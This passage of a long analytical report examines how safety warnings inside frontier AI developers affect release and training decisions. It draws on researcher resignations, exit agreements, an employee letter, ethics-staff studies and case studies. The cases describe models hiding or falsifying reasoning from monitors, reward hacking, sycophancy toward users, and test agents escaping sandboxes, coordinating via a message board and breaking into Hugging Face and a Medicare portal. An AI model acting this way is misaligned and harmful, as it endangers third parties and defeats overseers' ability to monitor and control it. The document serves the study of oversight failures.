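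The number of departing researchers who agree counts in their favour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns. It argued that similar warnings from several companies deserve an answer, even if one or two could easily be dismissed as outliers. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the witnesses are. Ten people who reached the same forecast after reading the same essays about superintelligence supply little more evidence than one would, whereas each person who watched a different team cut a test short adds a separate piece of evidence.

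AI safety is a small field whose members read each other's work and move between the same few employers. Their departures also tend to happen close together. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that Sharma and a researcher at OpenAI left in the same week of February 2026. Coxon, Engels and Chughtai all went public within a week in September. A shared event or one person's example could cause such a cluster.

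For this reason, the researchers' agreement about what happens inside the companies is stronger evidence than their agreement about the future. Leike complained about computing power in 2024, Hitzig about advertising in 2026, and Zarkesh about how hard it was to justify any decision that might slow Anthropic down. Each describes growth or competition putting pressure on a principle the company had announced. They did different jobs at two companies, and a reader can accept all three accounts without taking a view on human extinction.

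Researchers who speak out also risk their careers and money, which is a reason to think they are sincere, although sincere people can be wrong. A researcher who publicly criticises one frontier developer may find it harder to get a job at another, and one who owns shares in the company loses money if investors take the criticism seriously. Until May 2024, OpenAI researchers who spoke out could lose even pay they had already earned.

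### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Such a promise, known as a non-disparagement clause, goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement because it can stop someone from giving an opinion or repeating a criticism that is already public.

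OpenAI had an unusually strong way to get people to sign. Much of its employees' pay came as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. Under the company's documents, a person could lose vested equity by refusing to sign, or by signing and later breaking the promise. For long-serving staff, that equity could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign, and said that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

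Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from 2023 that contained such terms. The signature shows that he had the opportunity to know, though executives sign long documents they haven't read closely.

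Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard departure papers. Former employees still had to keep company secrets. Someone who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders because of test results could now say so, but couldn't publish the results.

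OpenAI says it never used the threat, but an employee deciding whether to speak in 2023 had no way of knowing that the company would leave her equity alone. Because of the agreements, if someone left OpenAI before late May 2024 and said nothing, or wrote only a polite farewell, that is hardly evidence that they were content.

Two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risks, and to stop using vested pay to punish such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, because whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The Hill quoted their complaint that confidentiality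 agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

Six of the 13 withheld their names. OpenAI had already withdrawn its clause by then, so the clause was probably only one of several reasons people in the industry kept quiet.

### Employees who stayed

Current employees avoid part of the sampling problem because they have not selected themselves by leaving. When they speak publicly, though, they have a reason to soften their criticism, since they have a salary and shares to protect. A journalist can remove that reason by promising anonymity, but then readers cannot judge what each source could have known.

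Axios published the largest collection of such accounts on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that these models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests.

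Mills gave two technical reasons. First, a more capable model is better at cheating in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. The cheating can include getting round a safety guardrail. Second, researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning before they act, so that a monitor can catch a dangerous plan. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitor.

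Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

The article's accusation about values is brief and comes late. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees at frontier companies also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

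This fear concerned a choice that executives had not yet made. The companies were still holding the models back when Axios published the story, as one would expect if safety was taking priority, at least for now. Mills did not say how many of her sources worked at each company, or how many made the accusation about profits rather than speaking only about the technical problem. Some people who described the debates were outside both companies.

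Even so, unlike the resignation letters, the story describes a type of test result and reports that people inside the companies know about it and are arguing over what follows from it. In the invented example of the Friday launch, several versions of the finding never reached the point of being argued over. If Mills's sources are right, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have noticed and reported the danger, but it is not yet clear whether this will change the decision.

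In reply, a spokesperson for OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more time for security. The Anthropic spokesperson also argued against one solution that some insiders favoured, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

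IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the story included no response from executives to the specific accusation about profits. It also quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A public hearing would let others question the employees about what they had seen, which readers of an anonymous report can't do.

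Calvin French-Owen gave a more favourable account of OpenAI. He worked there as an engineer for about a year, helped build its coding tool Codex, and published the essay *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving. He described no quarrel behind his departure. He wrote that safety got more attention inside the company than outsiders supposed, and that many people worked on it. They focused more on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and hidden instructions that hijack a model, than on theoretical ones, such as a model that seeks power. He thought OpenAI should publish more of this work.

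French-Owen's essay is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI simply neglected safety, but it conflicts less with Leike's complaint. Leike's team worked on how to control systems more intelligent than people, which French-Owen would have put among the theoretical risks. A company could staff its work on practical risks generously and still leave that team short of computing power. French-Owen also recalled with pride that his team had taken Codex from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. A safety team would have had to fit its tests into the same seven weeks.

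He was not on a safety team, and he left a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is now harder to treat a model escaping its limits as a theoretical risk, so a division of effort that looked sensible in mid-2025 may look much worse today.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many more employees signed the public statement Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of AI development once AI systems do much of the research themselves. They warned that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

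The number of signatories depends on the date. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), based on a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, counts 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter's own site showed 1,171 a day later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher figure, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324.

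These people should not be counted as dissenters, because leaders at their companies signed too. They included Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies posted supportive replies, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

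The request was also modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text did not call for a stop or a pause. Some signatories had doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, wrote that attempting it without proper care could do more harm than good, and that he signed because he would rather people plan it than improvise it in a crisis.

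The letter does support the departing researchers' account of competition. The signatories stated that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They include the executives who decide when to train and release models, as well as their employees. This explanation suits the executives, as it did in Amodei's and Altman's replies to Coxon. But they would have had little reason to admit such pressure if they did not feel it.

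Seventy of the first-day signatories added public comments, and a few went further than the letter. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, wrote that safety gets "reactionary, well intentioned, momentary attention" across the industry before everyone returns to the race. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks.

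These people wrote under their own names while still employed, and their accounts are close to what Robinson and Zarkesh said after leaving. But they are only a handful of the 70, and none of them pointed to a specific decision. Hadfield reported pressure to cut corners but didn't say that anyone had done so, and in the same comment he wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

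The list of names also bears on the sampling problem. Coxon, Engels and Chughtai all appear in akrolsmir's copy, under the employers they would leave within weeks. They later said more alarming things than the letter contained, but more than a thousand colleagues joined them in asking for a way to slow down, so on that point at least they were not outliers.

Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 (nearly a quarter) signed anonymously, even though senior executives had signed first and the companies approved. Some may just value their privacy. But if even a few were worried about their careers, a public statement with sharper criticism would probably have collected far fewer names.

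### Studies of ethics staff

Social scientists have interviewed a different group of employees about similar problems. Technology companies hire these employees to work on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which usually means fairness, privacy and accountability. The researchers promised anonymity, asked each person similar questions and published their methods, so their evidence is more systematic than a set of resignation letters.

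Product launches are the most consistent obstacle in these studies. Ali and colleagues, whose interviews included the intern's story described earlier, found that power in the companies centred on releasing new products. Ethics recommendations were likely to go unaddressed if they threatened to stall a launch or take up too much time. Metrics were a second barrier, because companies rewarded staff for figures tied to revenue from new products, and ethics staff found it hard to quantify the results of their work. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

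Most interviewees found product teams agreeable, and one, called Kate in the paper, described colleagues as saying "I'm happy to help you." But the interviewees lacked support from leadership and had to win over one team at a time. Those who raised objections took a considerable personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews, so fewer than one in six took part. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded because they feared for their positions. The low participation rate could bias the results in either direction, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while those with the most serious stories may be the most afraid to.

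In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who worked on responsible-AI projects in industry. They sorted the practices they heard about into common, emerging and hoped-for ones. Interviewees most commonly described a lack of accountability, incentives that did not match the aims of their work, and companies that responded only to outside pressure. Robinson made much the same complaint about OpenAI five years later, when he criticised it for waiting for problems to appear.

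Rakova and colleagues also discussed their early findings in a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to create a power of veto at every level of an organisation. With a veto, an employee could stop a release without first persuading the people whose bonuses depend on it.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners", the people companies make responsible for ethics, to find the beliefs behind such obstacles. They identified three that conflict with the job, which Ali and colleagues list as technological solutionism, meritocracy and market fundamentalism. Roughly, these are the beliefs that every problem has a technical fix, that talented people can be trusted to find it, and that a company cannot do what the market will not reward. Ethics owners work in companies guided by these beliefs, so they tend to present their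 work in the same terms. Robinson's remark about the "unimpeded optimism" of very confident people is close to the first two beliefs.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 from a wider group of software engineers about what worried them and what they felt able to do about it. Participants came from five continents and worked in charities and contracting firms as well as technology companies. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry ought to exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not get their concerns resolved. Some could not risk losing their jobs, and others were held back by their organisations' incentives. The researchers concluded that training engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough, since many already recognise them but lack the power to act.

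Some of the evidence comes from auditors, who examine algorithms for harm and are often outsiders. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people involved in this work and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. According to Ali and colleagues, 80 per cent of the auditors surveyed said they had made recommendations that were not implemented.

The 80 per cent is a share of auditors, so the survey shows that most of them have made a recommendation that a company didn't adopt, but not how often this happens. An auditor who saw a company adopt 49 of 50 recommendations would count towards the 80 per cent, and so would one who saw it reject all 50. Some of the rejected advice may also have been bad.

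*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, is the newest and smallest study. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI systems and compared their answers with public documents. The practitioners described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection and enforced their ethical standards weakly. They said that good intentions at the start of a project weakened as deadlines approached, and that staff often had to justify the time they spent on fairness. However, Malone-Gawu's statement of the problem already included institutional priorities that favour efficiency over fairness, so the study was not a strong test of that idea. It is more useful as a sign that practitioners were still making these complaints several years after Rakova's interviews.

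The studies support what the departing researchers said about launches and incentives, and they don't rely on people who resigned in protest. Their shared weakness is that nearly everyone interviewed worked in ethics or auditing. A product manager might remember the same meetings differently, and could probably name recommendations that her team adopted without objection.

### From fairness teams to catastrophic-risk teams

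The people who test frontier models for catastrophic risks have some advantages over the fairness staff in these studies. Their companies' written safety frameworks set thresholds and oblige the company to act when a test result crosses one. Ali's interviewees rarely had such a rule to appeal to. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's research on corporate privacy, which found that broad, ambiguous outside requirements made companies rely on the judgement of their own privacy professionals and so gave those professionals more power. Staff who interpret a safety framework could gain influence in a similar way.

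Their leaders are also more sympathetic, at least in public. Amodei and Altman have both said that the industry may need to slow down, which is more support than most fairness teams have had from a chief executive. Experienced AI researchers can also find another job quickly, so losing one would hurt them less than it would many of the engineers in Widder's study. But they may own shares worth far more than their salaries.

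Measurement could help or hinder catastrophic-risk teams compared with fairness teams. Testers can measure how often a model completes a cyberattack, and executives find numbers hard to ignore. But a fairness team can check after launch whether a product makes more errors for one group of users than another, while a catastrophic-risk team has no comparable way to check whether a delay was worthwhile.

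The finding about launch pressure is the most likely to apply to frontier developers. It appears in studies of many companies, and frontier developers compete at least as fiercely as those companies did. Testers would feel the pressure most when a worrying result falls below every threshold, as in the invented case of the model that switched off its log. They then have no rule to support them, so they have to persuade people, as a fairness team does. The finding about weak support from leaders is less likely to apply in its original form. If Zarkesh is right about how people at Anthropic justify staying ahead, a tester there who asks for a delay has to argue against a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

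Nobody appears to have published a comparable interview or survey study of catastrophic-risk teams at frontier developers. Such a study would be hard to do because the teams are so small that a description of a single incident could identify the person who gave it, and because the confidentiality agreements that kept people out of Ali's sample would apply here too. It would also have to avoid the problem with the auditors' survey, which researchers could do by asking each team to list every recommendation it had made in the past year and recording which ones the company accepted, which it rejected and why. They could then compare acceptance rates between companies.

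## When has a safety finding changed a decision, and when has it not?

No study appears to have counted how often frontier developers act on their safety staff's advice, but the companies have disclosed enough about a few decisions for outsiders to reconstruct them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, usually after something had gone wrong or when they announced a pause. OpenAI has disclosed far more than Anthropic, so its mistakes are easier to study, but that doesn't mean it made more of them.

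### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account of the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

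The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff then talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

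None of the testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned that work into a launch test. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track its overall progress than to stop a release.

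The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or a vague unease. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, the company does not name the person who decided or say whether anyone argued for a delay.

OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. The update had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the test measured whether users approved, so a sycophantic model would do well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard, the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so in this launch a measure of popularity outweighed a stated value, though no one had decided that it should.

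OpenAI acted fast once the model was in public use. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Reversing the launch was easy because the old model was ready to use.

OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for users to give early feedback.

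Under the new rule, a tester's unease formally counts in the decision, but there is no threshold for how much unease is enough. If the same testers again said only that something felt off, the people deciding would still have to guess what that meant. The testers could have asked for a few more days of testing, which is a much smaller request than cancelling the update.

A flattering chatbot can have serious consequences. In July 2025, a newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which covers sycophancy and OpenAI's response. The article does not show that this update harmed anyone, since OpenAI had withdrawn it within days.

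### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. The models worked as agents, which use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

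Many of the agents faced impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They found one another through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, and used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which later attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

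People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the sequence.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed instances of both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator's control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
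| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down, closed the known openings and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
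| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to stop the tests; they connected the two incidents on 20 July and OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

The internal team made its observation in late May, while OpenAI was still training the research model that later drove the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that during one of the model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Some earned a reward for probing, which reinforces the behavior. If the observation had led somebody to stop and examine the training, OpenAI might have fixed the model as well as the security hole.

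By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so suspicious traffic could look like a sign that the test was working.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to explain. By then, agents had taken over an internal service, and the responders had evidence of it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen the board in May and responders had traced it in June, but the company didn't get this information to the people running the July response. Those leaders dealt with a software flaw without knowing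 that they also had a problem with the models, which would look for another flaw once staff had closed the first. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The people with the authority to keep the tests closed did not know the most important fact, so this case differs from one in which a manager reads a warning and overrules it. They were in much the same position as the advisory group in the invented example, which read only "minor test issues, none blocking".

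OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), written for general readers, it wrote that they "should have" and admitted weaknesses in how staff had responded to and escalated the warnings.

OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests, where monitoring might have caught the agents. The company estimated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

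Afterwards OpenAI set out to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends partly on how many alarms are false. Suppose each precautionary stop loses half a day of testing, and one severe alarm in 20 comes before a serious escape that a stop would have prevented. OpenAI would lose 10 days of testing for every escape it prevented. After the Hugging Face attack, it lost two weeks of training on the models it meant to release, and Hugging Face had losses of its own. The rule looks much worse if only one alarm in 500 is real, because OpenAI would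 then lose 250 days of testing per escape prevented, and staff would soon be tempted to dismiss alarms.

METR's review corroborates OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but gives almost no independent evidence about the people involved. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the investigation, its planned remedies, and the earlier incidents in training. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report said otherwise.

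METR disclosed that concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced some judgement calls in the editing, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The answers to the most important questions about the warnings, such as whom the team in May told and what the on-call staff considered in June, still depend on OpenAI's own inquiry. Officials may eventually learn more. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

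### The Medicare portal

A third case concerns disclosure. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least 10 days later and possibly as many as 40.

A company can reasonably want to establish what its agents did before it alarms a government. But the owner of a system can't check for damage or close the opening until it knows that someone has entered. OpenAI had moved much faster in July, when it told Artifactory's maker about a security flaw the day after discovering the takeover and informed Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to the attack.

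The agents entered the portal about three weeks after the internal team saw other agents reaching the internet without permission. The dates alone don't show that the two events were connected. But if OpenAI had searched all running experiments in late May, it would have had a chance to find the weakness before June.

### Astra and the August pauses

OpenAI's decision about its next model, Astra, went differently. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

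A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also does if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had defined the level before Astra existed and had judged earlier models to be one level lower.

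OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The article suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

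The framework required action if the testers could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, even if they could not prove that it was. The uncertainty that had helped the GPT-4o update get released therefore counted against Astra. The framework also specified what the company had to do next, so nobody had to argue that this kind of result mattered. What the Hugging Face agents did was more alarming than a high test score, but in May and June no comparable rule required anyone to stop them.

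Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, and stressed that these were separate reasons because Astra had taken no part in the attack.

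OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers more thoroughly, attack its own defences to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly a fifth to the computing power an experiment needs. Monitoring still needs that extra computing power after the pause ends, and according to Leike, OpenAI's safety researchers were short of computing power in 2024.

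The pause was also partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and some research restarted as soon as it met the new requirements. This was sensible, because a company needs to run some experiments to learn whether its safeguards work. The two-week pause therefore applied only to one kind of training on one group of models.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and said that the safeguards were now good enough to release the model. A small group of testers would get access to the most advanced hacking abilities first.

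By then the company had turned the July attack into a test by adding decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The decoys were nearby systems that a cheating model might try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to break into the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without production safeguards. Astra never did. This is good evidence that the finding reached the people who train and test models, though the test covers only a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for.

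### The shelved release

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the OpenAI decision most like the invented Friday launch, except that the company held the model back.

OpenAI had prepared for such a result. After the GPT-4o case, it had said that bad behaviour could block a launch. For Astra, it had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before even staff could use it, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Testers in 2026 could therefore point to rules that GPT-4o's testers did not have.

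The decision also makes the decoy test less reassuring. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date on 1 September. Later that month, it decided that a model with the next version number wasn't safe enough to release.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models in particular environments for several weeks and had also suspended some evaluations. The pause came after two incidents that became known in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

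Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Yet if "several weeks" means at least three, the pause had probably begun by then. Both can be true if Anthropic meant its overall pace and had stopped only its riskiest training. Even so, outsiders who judged the company by its public statements would have thought it less cautious than it was, which is the opposite of the gap the departing researchers described.

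Anthropic also reportedly reversed three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The company would have lost some computing time and been briefly delayed. That is a modest sacrifice, but small corrections like this are the easiest for companies to make before a problem grows.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a pretraining run for security reasons, which is a bigger step. Dario Amodei discussed the delay in the second of his "We Must Pace the Frontier" essays, in December 2026. Nobody could have tested the model at that stage, so Anthropic had to act on what it knew about earlier models and its own defences. Such an early delay is the kind of decision Robinson thought was missing at OpenAI.

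In the same essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A reply on the blog thezvi said that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases has no choice. It also pointed out that Amodei had promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, but had not explained how the company would find out that it had reached that point. OpenAI had at least written down a test result for Astra that would oblige it to act.

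### What the decisions had in common

| Case | Criterion set in advance | Who held authority | How public the harm was | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | OpenAI, which names no individual | No harm yet | A delayed update |
| GPT-4o withdrawal, three days later | None | OpenAI | Visible to ChatGPT's users | About a day's work |
| Agents' warnings, May to early July 2026 | No clear rule for stopping | On-call staff, then the leaders of the incident response | Known only inside OpenAI | Interrupted training or tests |
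| Medicare portal, August to September 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI | The Australian government did not know | An embarrassing disclosure |
| Astra work paused, 7 August 2026 | Yes, the Critical threshold | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | Astra had harmed nobody | Slower development and a possible delay to release |
| Two-week pause and hold on the largest run | Partly | OpenAI's leadership | Hugging Face attack public since July | Two weeks of some training; the largest run waited until 28 August |
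| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Probably, in the release tests | OpenAI's leadership | The model was unreleased | A planned launch |
| Anthropic's training and evaluation pause | Unclear | Anthropic | Incidents public since late July | Several weeks of some training and tests |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining run | Unclear | Anthropic | No model yet to cause harm | A later start on a frontier model |

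How much a precaution would disrupt a company's work doesn't explain well whether the company takes it. OpenAI declined to interrupt one test run in June, then gave up weeks of training on its most important models in the summer. Decisions about small disruptions may be more dangerous because nobody senior looks at them.

A better explanation is whether the company had set a threshold in advance. Astra crossed one that OpenAI had already set, and the company acted within a day. The GPT-4o testers and the staff who saw the message board had no such threshold to cite, and their warnings failed. But a threshold isn't strictly necessary. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders were alarmed enough to take steps in August that its framework did not cover, and the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

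In the Hugging Face case, the warnings did not reach the leaders who had the authority to act on them, and once senior people understood what had happened, they paused a great deal. The resignation letters, by contrast, mostly describe leaders whose priorities are wrong. The GPT-4o launch fits the letters slightly better, since OpenAI knew that testers were uneasy and chose to launch, although what it knew was vague.

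Hindsight makes the failures look more obvious than they were. The public knows about the on-call staff's decision on 27 June only because of what happened in July. If they and their colleagues had let 50 other strange test runs continue that year without harm, no company would have published a report about it. Outsiders might also never hear about a warning that led someone to quietly cancel an experiment. Judging the June decision fairly would require the full list of alarms and what the staff knew about each one at the time.

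### Do companies stop only after a public incident?

Critics who call the companies reactive could point out that every costly pause with a known date came after the Hugging Face attack. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI told the public about its part in the attack. It stopped all training of the responsible research model on 25 July, restricted Astra on 7 August and announced the wider slowdown on 18 August. Anthropic's pause also followed incidents that had become public.

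However, the strict form of the claim is false. OpenAI shut down Artifactory on 5 July, when the public knew nothing about the agents, although it allowed the tests to resume two days later. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and by 17:37 staff had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs. Hugging Face had already disclosed its break-in, but OpenAI's responders did not discover the connection until the next day, so they had stopped the tests because of what they could see on their own network.

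Anthropic's reversal of three days of training is another exception, if the reports are right. The company had a version of Mythos on the market by June, so it must have trained the preview before the summer's incidents became public. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of exception. OpenAI made it when there had been many public incidents, but Astra had not caused any of them.

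The exceptions from before 21 July each lasted only days and affected a single service, test or stretch of training. The claim therefore still holds in a weaker form. Before the summer of 2026, no company is known to have accepted a long and expensive delay because of a finding that only its own staff had seen.

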